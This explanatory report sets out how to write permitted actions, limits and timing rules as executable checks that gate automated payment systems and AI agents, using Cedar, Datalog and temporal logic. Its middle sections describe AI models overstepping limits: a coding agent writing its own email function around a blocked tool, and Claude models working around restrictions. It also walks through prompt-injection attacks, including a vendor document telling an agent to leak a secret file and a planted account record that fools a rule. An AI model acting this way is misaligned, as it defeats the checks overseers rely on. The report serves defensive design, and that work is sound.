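# Writing permitted actions, limits and irreversible commitments as executable rules for automated decision systems

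## What is a decision frame, and what does it state?

An automated decision system is software that selects and carries out actions with consequences outside itself. For example, it might pay invoices, cancel orders, trade shares or decide insurance claims. It may be driven by fixed rules, a trained model or an AI agent, which is a language model that chooses its own next step and operates other software. A decision frame explicitly states what such a system may do, when and under what conditions, and which steps nobody can undo. If the frame is executable, a program checks every proposed action against it before the action takes effect.

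For example, a program that pays a company's suppliers might be allowed to pay only approved suppliers, up to €10,000 per payment and €50,000 per day. It must pay within 30 days of the invoice's approval, but not until the supplier's bank details have been unchanged for 72 hours, since a fraudster can divert a payment by replacing the account number. The account must hold enough money, and the invoice must match the order. Nobody can recall a transfer after its release, so the program holds each one for four hours first, and a transfer above €5,000 also needs a person's approval.

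These rules fall into four parts.

| Part of the frame | Rules in the example | What a check has to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Approved suppliers only; at most €10,000 a payment and €50,000 a day | Supplier list, amount, the day's earlier payments |
| Timing rules | Within 30 days of invoice approval; bank details unchanged for 72 hours | Clock, approval date, date of the last change to the details |
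| Feasibility checks | The account holds the money; the order matches the invoice | Balance, order, invoice |
| Irreversible commitments | Four-hour hold before release; a person's approval above €5,000 | Start of the hold, record of the approval |

Sorting the rules takes some judgment. The daily limit is listed with the permitted actions because it sets how large the permission is, though it could also count as a timing rule because it counts payments over a period. The 30-day deadline requires a payment, while every other rule in the table can stop one, so a program that can only stop payments will never meet the deadline. The frame also marks the irreversible action and attaches extra precautions to it. Deleting a database, as happened at the software company PocketOS, can call for the same treatment.

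### From proposal to commit

In this setting, an action is one concrete operation with all its details filled in, such as paying €7,500 to a specific account for a specific invoice. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, point out that a request passes through several versions before it becomes a bank instruction, so a manager's approval may cover an earlier version than the one that runs. They therefore apply the check to the final candidate action, including its amount and recipient.

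The state is the set of facts on which the rules depend, such as the balance, the supplier list and the date of the last change to the bank details. This set could grow without end, but Pang, Xie and colleagues (2026), whose *DNative-Twin* system reconstructs the decisions of AI agents, offer a usable test of what to include. A fact belongs in the state if changing it could change what the system ought to do. The trace is the ordered record of the actions the system has already taken. The system needs the trace to apply the daily limit, because a payment breaks that limit only when added to earlier ones.

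The gate is the program that receives a proposed action and allows it, blocks it or escalates it, which means suspending it until a person or another system decides. Suppose the decision system has paid out €44,000 today and proposes a payment of €7,500. The gate blocks it because the day's total would reach €51,500, which is over the limit. A payment of €5,500 would bring the total to €49,500, which is within the limit, but the gate escalates it because the payment exceeds €5,000.

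*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) puts the same arrangement into mathematics as a labeled transition system, that is, a set of states $S$, a set of action labels, and a relation recording which action leads from which state to which other. The labels split into the system's own actions $A$, which the gate governs, and environment actions, which change the state without asking anyone. A clerk edits a supplier's bank details; another department draws on the account. Two functions then describe what happens to a proposal:

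$$D: S \times A \to \mathcal{D}, \qquad T: S \times A \to S.$$

$D$ takes the current state and the proposed action and returns a verdict. $T$ takes the same pair and returns the new state, in which the money has gone. The gate computes $D$, and the commit is the moment $T$ changes the outside state. Many practical systems run the two as separate operations, so an environment action can occur between them.

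The payment program checks each proposal at a gate, holds it for four hours, and then releases the payment. The release is the commit. Wu and colleagues define an "execution boundary" as the last point at which a system can still deny an action before its outside effect. Here that point comes at the end of the hold. If the gate runs only when the proposal arrives, its check is four hours old by then, and bank details may have changed in the meantime.

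Pang and colleagues also record the proposal and the commit separately, and their procurement example shows why. Two runs of a purchasing agent both return "approve". In the first, the agent has read a current supplier alert, applied the valid policy, received a successful response to its budget query and passed its recommendation to an authorized manager. In the second, the alert is stale, the budget query has timed out and somebody has overridden the process informally. Checking only the output can't distinguish the two runs, so a gate must also check the state and the authority behind a proposal.

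### The frame and the objective

The objective, not the frame, determines which permitted action is best. Suppose the program has €12,000 left under today's limit and three invoices waiting, each with a discount for early payment: one of €7,000 with €140 off, one of €5,000 with €90 off, and one of €9,000 with €270 off. Its objective is to collect the largest total discount. Under the spending limit alone, it would pay only the €9,000 invoice, because €270 is more than the €230 from the other two together. But that supplier changed its bank details yesterday, so the 72-hour rule forbids the payment. The best permitted action is to pay the other two invoices, with a person's approval for the larger.

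*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto on how organizations might manage AI agents, makes nearly the same distinction. It calls the rules on what is allowed the normative frame and the specification of how to reach a goal the operational frame. In its example, an agent rejects late student assignments. A designer could prescribe the agent's steps: look up the student, record the details, send an email. The designer could instead forbid the agent to delete a rejected assignment without informing the student, and let it arrange the rest. The prohibition gives the agent more freedom and is usually the better way to write the rule for a system that can plan. A fixed sequence of steps breaks when circumstances change, whereas the prohibition still covers sequences its author never thought of.

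### Why a good score must not buy off a failed condition

Many deployed systems have no separate frame. They add up signals and act when the total is high enough. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, calls this compensatory scoring and contrasts it with a "Right-to-Act" test built from required conditions. Each condition $C_i$ returns 1 if it holds for an action and 0 if it fails. The system may carry out only the actions in the region

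$$F = \{a \in A : C_i(a) = 1 \text{ for every } i\}.$$

Lavi calls $F$ the feasible region. It covers every required condition, so it is wider than the feasibility checks in the table above. A compensatory system instead gives each signal $x_i$, a number between 0 and 1, a weight $w_i$, and acts when

$$S(a) = \sum_i w_i x_i(a) \ge \theta.$$

Suppose the payment program used such a score, with 0.3 for an approved supplier, 0.3 for an invoice that matches the order, 0.2 for an ordinary amount and 0.2 for stable bank details, and paid at 0.75 or above. A fraudster could replace a genuine supplier's account number and wait for the next genuine invoice. That payment would lose only the 0.2 for stable bank details, so it would score 0.8 and the program would send the money to the fraudster.

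Lavi proves that the two kinds of system are not equivalent by constructing a case like this one, in which the remaining signals are strong enough to reach the threshold, though they aren't always. They can make up for a failed condition $k$ exactly when its weight is no larger than the slack in the score, $w_k \le \sum_i w_i - \theta$. The slack here is 0.25, so stable bank details (weight 0.2) can be missing without blocking the payment, but the supplier's approval (0.3) cannot. If the threshold rises to 0.85, the slack falls to 0.15 and any single failure blocks the payment. Lavi's corollary holds that no choice of weights is adequate unless the score becomes a system of hard constraints. With yes-or-no signals, the higher threshold turns the score into such a system, so the corollary is close to true by definition.

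The practical case for required conditions seems stronger than the theorem. Protection that depends on the weights is easy to lose by accident. If a colleague adds a fifth signal worth 0.2, perhaps for a long history with the supplier, and leaves the threshold at 0.85, the slack rises to 0.35. Other signals can then make up for the failure of any one condition again, although nobody has changed a safeguard. By contrast, adding a fifth required condition can only narrow what the program may do.

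Lavi gives the hypothetical example of an online platform considering disabling an account. Repeated flags, resemblance to known abuse, high model confidence and a suspicious history push the score past the threshold, but nobody has verified the context, and the signals might come from a compromised device or coordinated false reports. The Right-to-Act test returns "non-action", which means deferring, escalating or asking for more information. Lavi offers no data on how often such a test would help.

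The objective in a decision frame is often still a score, and a required condition can contain one ("estimated fraud risk below 2%"). Some conditions are hard to state as yes-or-no tests, and Lavi concedes that turning a decision into such tests takes work specific to the field. When nobody can turn a condition written in ordinary language into an explicit test, Pang and colleagues send the matter to review rather than assume that the condition holds.

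### A manual, an instruction or a check

The 72-hour rule could be kept in three places. One is the accounts department's manual, where it works when a clerk has read it and remembers it while busy. A clerk can also understand the rule's purpose, and so may be suspicious of a change made 80 hours ago.

When the rule is given to a language model as an instruction ("do not pay a supplier whose bank details changed in the last 72 hours"), it influences which payments the model proposes, and may do so very reliably. But the instruction cannot block a wrong payment once the model has proposed it. Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh*, a design for a gate in front of AI agents, that both prompts and model training act before execution and cannot enforce a refusal once a proposal has reached a system that acts on it.

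In executable form, the rule is a comparison between two timestamps, written in ordinary code or in a policy language such as Cedar, and the payment service refuses any transfer that lacks the gate's approval. Fatmi's prototype, holding 256 policies on a single workstation, took a median of 2.24 milliseconds per decision. None of 10,000 attempts to bypass the gate by calling a tool directly succeeded. Fatmi calls the design non-bypassable, which is a stronger claim than the measurements support. On the paper's own measure of coverage, about 7 in 10,000 execution attempts in normal operation ended in an execution without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes this gap to faults and malformed requests that the test setup introduced on purpose.

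A running check also depends on accurate inputs. If the supplier file shows the wrong date for the last change, the gate will compare the timestamps correctly and still let the payment through. Wu and colleagues state that their scheme does not establish that the evidence is true or that anyone's intent is correct. The other two places are still useful, because a model given the rule makes fewer proposals that the gate will reject, and people need a manual to understand why the gate turned them down.

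### Two roots

The idea of writing a decision down in parts comes from decision analysis. According to INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, Ronald Howard of Stanford University coined the phrase "decision analysis". *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) dates the phrase to 1963 and describes the discipline as capturing a situation "in a formal but transparent manner". *An Assessment of Decision Analysis* (Howard, 1980) explains that a decision has alternatives, along with the decision-maker's information and preferences, which the procedure represents explicitly. These parts carry over fairly well to automated decision systems, where permitted actions are the alternatives, the state holds the information, and preferences become the objective.

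Decision analysis advises a person, who remains free to ignore it, so it needs no gate. It also allows trade-offs that a frame would prohibit. In an essay in the 1984 collection, Howard calculates what payment a person should want for swallowing a pill that kills with a probability of, say, one in 10,000. For risks that one person imposes on another, he instead uses a ceiling, which is much closer to a required condition. A court could enforce the ceiling by injunction unless the person imposing the risk carried insurance for the damages.

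The idea of enforcement comes from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, covers computers that people with different security clearances had to share. It addresses the threat of a legitimate user who writes a hostile program. The study proposes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson requires that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that the system always invokes it, and that it is small enough to analyze and test completely.

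GCOS III, an operating system of the time, met none of these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system as a whole couldn't serve as the monitor either, because nobody could fully test its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and intruders had repeatedly broken into it during security exercises. For the payment program, the same requirements mean that the agent cannot edit the gate, that there is no other route to the bank, and that the rules stay few and simple enough to test. Anderson's list was simpler than a decision frame. It was a matrix of users and files, with entries such as "read" and "write". It didn't include the time or a balance, or distinguish permitted steps by how hard they were to undo.

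### Other names for the same thing

"Decision frame" has no standard definition, and its best-known meaning differs from the one used in this report. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used it to mean a decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice. *Deciding on the Decision Situation to Analyze*, an article in a decision analysis journal, treats the right frame as the right choice of problem to work on.

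Recent papers on AI agents describe much the same object under different names. Calvanese and colleagues use "frame" for the rules. Fatmi's "Action Authorization Boundary" and Wu and colleagues' "execution boundary" refer to the place where a program applies the rules, and Lavi's "Right-to-Act" refers to the test it applies there. The distinction matters when comparing the papers because a program can correctly enforce badly written rules.

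The psychological sense of "decision frame" helps explain the executable one. Tversky and Kahneman found that people's choices shift with the wording of a problem. An executable frame should give the same verdict whatever form a request takes. Fatmi's gate therefore converts each proposal to a standard form before evaluating it, so that two requests with the same fields in a different order count as the same action.

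## How are permitted actions written as rules?

A programmer can write the payment program's permissions as if-statements inside the program. Many companies instead use a separate policy language, so that staff can read, change and test the rules without touching the rest of the code. Examples include Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon's cloud business AWS, and Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent. Several systems build on Datalog, an older language for querying databases. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes Cedar rules that govern AI agents' tool calls and can refer to each call's parameters.

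### Listing the actions and the rules

Before anyone can permit an action, the rules need a name for it and a type for each of its details. Cedar keeps these in a schema. In the notation of Cedar's *Human-readable schema format*, a schema for the payment program could look like this:

```
entity Agent;
entity Supplier = { approved: Bool };

action "pay" appliesTo {
  principal: Agent,
  resource: Supplier,
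  context: { cents: Long, paidToday: Long, managerApproved: Bool }
};

action "changeBankDetails" appliesTo {
  principal: Agent,
  resource: Supplier
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is the thing the action affects, and the context holds the details of this one request. `Long` is a whole number, so the amounts are in cents. The schema includes changing a supplier's bank details because the program might try it, but a schema permits nothing. Permissions come from policies, and a policy in Cedar either permits or forbids:

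```
@id("pay-approved")
permit (principal == Agent::"payments", action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.approved && context.cents > 0 };

@id("payment-limit")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.cents > 1000000 };

@id("daily-limit")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.paidToday + context.cents > 5000000 };

@id("needs-approval")
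forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.cents > 500000 }
unless { context.managerApproved };
```

The condition `context.cents > 0` looks superfluous, but a `Long` can be negative, and a payment of minus €20,000 would pass every upper limit.

According to Cedar's documentation, the engine returns Deny if any `forbid` policy applies. Otherwise, it returns Allow if any `permit` policy applies, and Deny if no policy applies. Giving prohibitions precedence is usually called deny-overrides, and refusing whatever no rule covers is usually called default deny.

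Suppose, as before, that the program has already paid out €44,000 today. It now makes three proposals.

| Proposal | Policies that apply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pay €4,500 to an approved supplier | `pay-approved` | Allow |
| Pay €7,500 to an approved supplier, with a manager's approval | `pay-approved`, `daily-limit` | Deny, citing `daily-limit` |
| Change a supplier's bank details | None | Deny, citing nothing |

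The €7,500 payment is permitted and a manager has approved it, but the program can't make it because it would break the daily limit, and prohibitions override permissions. No rule forbids changing bank details, but the program still can't do it without a rule that permits it. Cedar's designers chose these two properties to make policies easier to read. A reader can understand a `forbid` policy without knowing which permissions exist now or will be added later.

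Cedar denies by default, while in Rego the author has to write the default, usually as a line that sets `allow` to false. Some systems leave the choice open. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents that run commands on a computer, and its main policy allows whatever its 24 rules don't cover. Under default deny, a forgotten rule causes a false block, which stops a permitted action, and somebody usually complains, whereas under default allow it causes a miss, which lets a forbidden action through, perhaps without anyone noticing. Default deny therefore suits the payment program, which needs only a handful of actions, but it is much less practical for an agent that edits files and runs programs all day.

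### When the checker breaks

A gate fails closed if a fault in the gate blocks the action, and fails open if a fault lets it through. Denying by default doesn't guarantee that a gate fails closed. Cedar denies by default, but the policies above can still fail open.

If a bug in the accounting system drops `paidToday` from a request, Cedar can't evaluate `daily-limit`, so it records an error and ignores that policy. `pay-approved` still applies, so Cedar allows the payment however much the company has already paid that day. If the daily limit were a condition inside `pay-approved` instead, the same error would disable the permission and block the payment. But Cedar wouldn't then report the limit as the reason for a refusal, and a second `permit` policy could allow a payment that `pay-approved` doesn't.

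Cedar's designers considered denying every request when any policy has an error. They rejected this because an application that worked with 100 policies could start refusing everything when somebody added a faulty 101st. Their decision seems a reasonable default for a photo-sharing site. For payments, the gate should probably refuse whenever Cedar reports an error. An application can do this because Cedar's response includes the errors.

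Checking the policies against the schema in advance removes most such errors. Cedar's validator catches misspelled names, comparisons between text and numbers, and conditions that can never be true. Misspellings are more dangerous in a `forbid` policy, where they silently remove a safeguard, than in a `permit` policy, where users lose access and report it. The developers have proved that a validated policy avoids most errors, provided each request matches the schema. The engine does not check by default that a request matches, so the application has to.

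Validation also leaves a few errors possible, including integer overflow. A payment of about 92 quadrillion euros would make the sum in `daily-limit` too large for 64 bits, and Cedar would skip the policy. Here `payment-limit` still blocks the payment. If `daily-limit` were the only limit, it would block a payment of €60,000 but not one large enough to cause an overflow.

The whole gate can also go down, which stops all payments and may make the company pay some invoices late. This is usually better than letting payments through unchecked, but stopping an action may be worse when the action is protective, such as freezing a stolen bank card.

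### What allow and deny leave out

Rules of conduct come in at least three kinds: permissions for what the program may do, prohibitions for what it must not do, and obligations for what it must do. Cedar's `permit` and `forbid` cover the first two. The 30-day deadline is an obligation, and no Cedar policy can express it, because a program that fails to act on an invoice makes no request for Cedar to evaluate. Something outside Cedar has to track the deadline.

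Cedar can't express escalation either. A payment of €5,500 without a manager's approval should go to a manager, but Cedar can only return Deny. The gate can partly work around this because the response includes `needs-approval` as the reason. However, when a prohibition applies, Cedar doesn't report whether any permission would have applied. A €5,500 payment to an unapproved supplier produces the same response, so a manager could approve it and Cedar would still refuse it. The gate can avoid this by evaluating the request a second time with `managerApproved` set to true, and calling the manager only if the second verdict is Allow.

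Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a richer answer than yes or no. In their AgentBound framework, each check of an action returns

$$J = (\text{verdict}, \text{constraints}, \text{obligations}, \text{provenance}).$$

Every action gets three judgments, one each from the access rights delegated to the agent, the rules signed by the agent's owner, and a description of the action's effects from the site where it will run. Each judgment contains: a verdict of permit, review or deny; constraints on how the action may run; obligations that must be met before it runs; and provenance, which records the version of the rules that produced the judgment. The strictest verdict applies, along with all the constraints and obligations from the three judgments.

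For a €7,500 payment early in the day, the delegated rights might return "permit", the company's own rules "review" with an obligation to obtain a manager's approval, and the bank's description "permit" with an obligation to notify the supplier first. The combined verdict is "review" with both obligations attached. A manager's approval would satisfy the first obligation, but it couldn't make the payment legal if the delegated rights stopped at €5,000. For proposed actions, this is a clear improvement on Cedar's two verdicts. But the obligations apply only when an action is proposed, so they don't make a program pay its invoices if it never proposes the payments. Rego is more flexible than Cedar because its rules can return structured data, such as a list of steps, but the program that receives the list still has to carry them out.

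### Rules that depend on what happened before

The daily limit depends on the payments already made that day, but Cedar keeps no record of them. The rule needs only their total, so the payment service adds them up and passes the result in as `paidToday`. This total must still be correct when the money is sent.

Other rules must account for what the agent has already done. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and send email. Each action is harmless alone, but together they may leak confidential data. Ordinary access control cannot tell these cases apart because it normally ignores the agent's earlier actions. The paper therefore defines a policy as a function of the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed action and the state of the organization. The paper is conceptual and reports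 no experiments.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built a gate of this kind, called FORGE, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). In its main example, an agent summarizes a document from an outside vendor. The document contains a prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent, in this case to send internal data to the attacker. The agent reads the document, opens a secret file and proposes an email to an outside address.

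FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as an event, then links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. A tool's result depends on the call that produced it, and anything a language model writes depends on every message in its context. The resulting graph is more informative than a log when several agents work at once, because one event can precede another without affecting it.

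When the agent proposes the email, FORGE suspends the call and turns the relevant part of the graph into facts. The facts are that the vendor's document $d$ is untrusted input, the secret file's contents $s$ are sensitive input, the email $m$ goes to an external address, and $m$ depends on both $d$ and $s$. Datalog rules derive further facts from these. In the rules below, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and".

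```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

Deny(x) :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

The first rule makes $d$ tainted, and the second makes $m$ tainted because it depends on $d$. A matching pair of rules derives `HasSecret` for $s$ and then for $m$. All three conditions of the last rule now hold, so FORGE derives `Deny(m)` and blocks the email. The second rule refers to itself, so taint can spread along a chain of dependencies of any length. If the agent had saved its summary to a file and a second agent had emailed the file, the rule would still apply.

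FORGE also uses deny-overrides, and whoever deploys it sets the default. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so a missing fact can make a rule wrongly deny or wrongly allow an action. A rule that denies an action "if there is no approval" fails closed when somebody forgets to record the approval, while the email rule fails open when nobody has labeled the vendor's document as untrusted.

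The graph is designed to overestimate influence. FORGE has no view inside the language model, so it treats everything the model has read as affecting everything it writes next. After reading both files, the agent couldn't email an outside guest, even about lunch. In a small test of this scenario, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini under a prompt not to leak data sent the secret file to the attacker in all five trials. With the rules in force, it never sent the file to the attacker, and it still completed a harmless internal email every time.

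### What the rules cost on AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles banking, travel, Slack messages and office work while attackers hide instructions in the data it reads. They ran each configuration five times, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs each time. The agent used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the results below, it also used a simple defense included in the benchmark, which repeats the user's request after every batch of tool outputs.

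| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks scored as successful | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The last two columns differ because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the attacker's action, even if FORGE blocks it. The tool filter has a language model choose which tools the agent may use, based on the user's request.

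The information-flow policy resembles the email rule. It blocks every consequential action once the agent has read anything untrusted, and the agent completes only a third of its ordinary tasks. The provenance policy checks where each detail of an action came from. It can allow a payment after the agent has read a suspicious document if the user asked for a payment and the recipient comes from the user's request or the operator's records. With this policy, the agent completes nearly twice as many tasks at about the same security.

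The policy is also much harder to write. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the request doesn't name the file, so the policy recomputes which file in the listing is largest and compares it with the agent's choice. If the agent deletes that file and reads the listing again, another file is now the largest, and the rule would let the agent delete that one too. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a rule that blocks the deletion if a different file was largest in any listing the agent has seen. Even so, without the repeated request, the policy allowed three hotel bookings that attackers wanted, because it had no rule to compare a hotel's price and rating with what the user had asked for.

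Based on these numbers, such rules seem well justified where a single successful attack would do serious harm. Elsewhere, the tool filter seems a good option, since it stops most attacks with about half the loss in ordinary tasks. Results from a 2024 model are weak evidence of how often current agents follow injected instructions. The losses from overly broad rules are more likely to persist, because even a more capable agent can't complete a task that the gate forbids.

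### Checking the rules before use

Tests check a policy only on the examples they include. If a colleague changes `>` to `>=` while tidying up `payment-limit`, tests with payments of €9,000 and €11,000 still give the same results, but the program can no longer pay an invoice of exactly €10,000.

A tool described in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* finds such changes by covering all possible requests at once. It translates both versions of the policies into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist. To learn whether the new version permits anything extra, the solver looks for a request $r$ such that

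$$\text{new}(r) = \text{allow} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{old}(r) = \text{deny}.$$

If no such request exists, the new version permits nothing that the old one refused. The tool searches in both directions and reports whether the new version is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable (each version allows something the other denies). For the colleague's edit, it would report "less permissive".

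AWS gives a subtler example, a photo-sharing application in which one long rule lets owners see all their photos and lets everyone see public images. A developer splits it into three shorter rules, one of which forbids access to private files. The new version reads well, but it locks owners out of their own private photos, because a prohibition overrides every permission. Comparing the two versions with the tool reveals this loss of access. After the developer moves the exception for private files into the rule for public images, the tool proves that the corrected version is equivalent to the original.

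The tool also finds rules that have no effect. A permission may duplicate a broader one, contain contradictory conditions, or allow only requests that some prohibition denies. If the finance department added a permission for year-end payments between €10,000 and €20,000, `payment-limit` would block them all, and without the analysis the department would not find out until the payments failed in December.

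All these checks cover one request at a time, so they can't show that a secret never leaks through a series of permitted steps. Sistla and colleagues describe how each action changes the state and then prove that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, reaches a bad state. A language model drafts each proof and the proof checker Lean verifies it, so an error by the model can't produce a false guarantee. They proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy, including that an agent starting without secret data never takes any into its working memory. If a property fails, the language model looks for a sequence of actions that breaks it.

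Palumbo and colleagues note that checks on recursive Datalog rules can't always give a complete answer, and that for some richer languages no program can decide every such question. Comparing two versions of the rules also can't show whether either matches the company's written policy.

### Actions that never reach the gate

Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor is now called complete mediation. Every action the rules are meant to cover must pass through the gate before it takes effect. FORGE's guarantee depends on this condition and on accurate facts about events. To meet the condition, FORGE wraps the functions through which several agent frameworks call tools, along with two common Python libraries for web requests. The rules can't block an action that leaves by another channel, even if they have been proved correct. In a mild example from AgentDojo, the provenance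 policy with the repeated request in place let 10 of 4,745 attacks take effect. All 10 only required the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its reply, and FORGE checks only tool calls.

Complete mediation is harder to achieve for an agent that writes code. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such an agent could write its own function for sending email and bypass the email tool that the company controls. It could do this without any hostile aim, since a blocked tool can look like an obstacle to finishing a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took actions they should not have taken, some of them on US government agency websites. In some cases the model worked around a restriction. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. These individual cases don't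 show how common the behavior is, but they do show that restricting one route to a result may not prevent the result.

Listing every route in advance is difficult, so it is safer to make the other routes useless. FORGE can add a password or access key to a web request after approving it, so the agent does not need to hold the key. For the payment program, the company can give the bank credentials only to the payment service behind the gate. The program can then write and run any code, but the bank will act only on requests from the payment service.

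## How are timing rules written?

The payment program's Cedar policies don't track time. A timing rule compares the time of a proposed action with the times of earlier events, so someone has to record those events and state the comparison exactly. Five kinds of timing rule cover most needs.

| Kind | Example for the payment program | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Validity window | Release payments only between 08:00 and 18:00 | Staff are at work to notice a problem |
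| Required order | Pay an invoice only after someone has approved it | Someone has checked the debt before the money leaves |
| Waiting period | Wait 72 hours after a change of bank details | The real supplier has time to report a false change |
| Rate limit or quota | Pay at most €50,000 a day | An error can cost only so much before someone notices |
| Expiry | Treat an approval as void after 30 days | The order may have changed since |

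The office-hours window adds to the program's existing rules. Waiting periods are also useful before deletions, which the hosting company Railway delays by 48 hours.

### Two rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time. Its past-time form refers only to the trace so far, which suits a gate, because a gate must decide before anyone knows what happens next. The most useful operator is "once", written $\blacklozenge$. With a time bound $I$, the formula $\blacklozenge_I\,\varphi$ is true at time $t$ if $\varphi$ was true at some recorded time $t' \le t$ and the gap $t - t'$ lies within $I$. Two of the program's rules then become

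$$\text{pay}(i,s) \rightarrow \blacklozenge_{[0,\ 30\text{ days}]}\ \text{approved}(i)$$

$$\text{pay}(i,s) \rightarrow \neg\,\blacklozenge_{[0,\ 72\text{ hours})}\ \text{changed}(s)$$

The first rule means that whenever the program pays invoice $i$ to supplier $s$, someone approved that invoice within the last 30 days. The second means that nobody changed that supplier's bank details within the last 72 hours. A square bracket includes its endpoint and a round one excludes it. Here are both rules applied to a short trace with two suppliers, Alder and Birch.

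| Time (2026) | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 2 Nov, 09:00 | Manager approves invoice 101 from Alder | |
| Tue 3 Nov, 10:00 | Manager approves 102 from Birch and 103 from Alder | |
| Mon 16 Nov, 15:00 | Birch's bank details change | |
| Wed 18 Nov, 11:00 | Program proposes to pay 101 | Allow: approval 16 days old, no change |
| Wed 18 Nov, 11:05 | Program proposes to pay 102 | Block: details changed 44 hours ago |
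| Thu 19 Nov, 15:00 | Program proposes to pay 102 again | Allow: exactly 72 hours have passed |
| Fri 4 Dec, 10:00 | Program proposes to pay 103 | Block: approval 31 days old |

With a square bracket after "72 hours", the gate would also have blocked the payment on 19 November. This kind of mistake is easy to make. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that allows an export only if a consent is less than 24 hours old, but the paper's formula also accepts a consent that is exactly 24 hours old. An hour's difference is harmless there, but testing the exact boundary takes little effort.

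The first formula turns the 30 days into an expiry date, but it can't make the program pay by then. The two rules can also conflict. If Birch's details change on day 28, the wait ends on day 31, after the approval has expired. The company then misses its deadline and needs a new approval, although each rule looks reasonable alone.

"Once" has another weakness. If a manager approves an invoice on Monday and withdraws the approval on Tuesday, it remains true on Wednesday that someone once approved it. The operator "since", written $\mathcal{S}$, handles this:

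$$\text{pay}(i,s) \rightarrow \big(\neg\,\text{revoked}(i)\big)\ \mathcal{S}_{[0,\ 30\text{ days}]}\ \text{approved}(i)$$

This requires an approval in the last 30 days with no withdrawal after it.

Kekatos and colleagues tested rules of this type with MonPoly, a program that checks temporal formulas against a log. In their consent example, a user consents at hour 0 and again at hour 50, and an agent exports data at hours 12, 48 and 60. MonPoly reports only the export at hour 48. The researchers wrote this log themselves, so it shows that the rule works as defined, but not how often it would help.

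The recordings studied lack the facts needed to check timing rules. Three collections of AI agent runs, including AgentDojo, contain no timestamps. Explicit approvals appear in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs and in 6 of 483 attack sequences from another collection, STAC. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message and never gets a turn in which to approve anything. Without recorded approvals, a rule that requires prior approval flags every action of a risky type. Five such rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, along with 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. Runs can record approvals, as in τ-bench, where agents must ask customers to confirm changes and 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain permission before the change.

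A rule about earlier events also depends on who can write to the record of those events. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flags a transfer unless its recipient has appeared earlier as a party to a transaction. Compared with flagging every transfer, the rule cut false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70%. They then planted one line, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker, and the recipient counted as known in 94% of the 403 runs the rule had flagged. When they counted only answers to lookups the agent had made, the planted line no longer worked and detection stayed the same. An attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup could still succeed.

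### Counting up to the daily limit

The €50,000 limit requires addition, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that plain past-time temporal logic cannot aggregate numbers. A rule about a rolling window therefore needs either a separate finite record or a richer logic that can count and sum.

For a calendar-day limit, the record is a single number $c$. The payment service sets it to zero at midnight, the gate allows a payment of amount $a$ if $c + a \le 50{,}000$, and each payment then adds $a$ to $c$. A rolling limit instead covers the 24 hours before each payment. The service must keep the time $t_j$ and amount $a_j$ of every recent payment, and the gate allows a new one at time $t$ if

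$$a + \sum_{j:\ t - t_j < 24\text{ h}} a_j \le 50{,}000.$$

The same payment can be allowed under one of the two limits but not the other. In the examples below, every payment is for €10,000 and has a manager's approval, and we ignore the four-hour hold for now.

| Time | Proposed | Calendar-day limit | Rolling 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 22:00 | Four payments | Allow (total €40,000) | Allow (total €40,000) |
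| Tuesday 00:30 | One payment | Allow (€10,000) | Allow (€50,000) |
| Tuesday 00:40 | One payment | Allow (€20,000) | Block (would reach €60,000) |
| Tuesday 22:30 | One payment | Allow (€30,000) | Allow (€20,000) |

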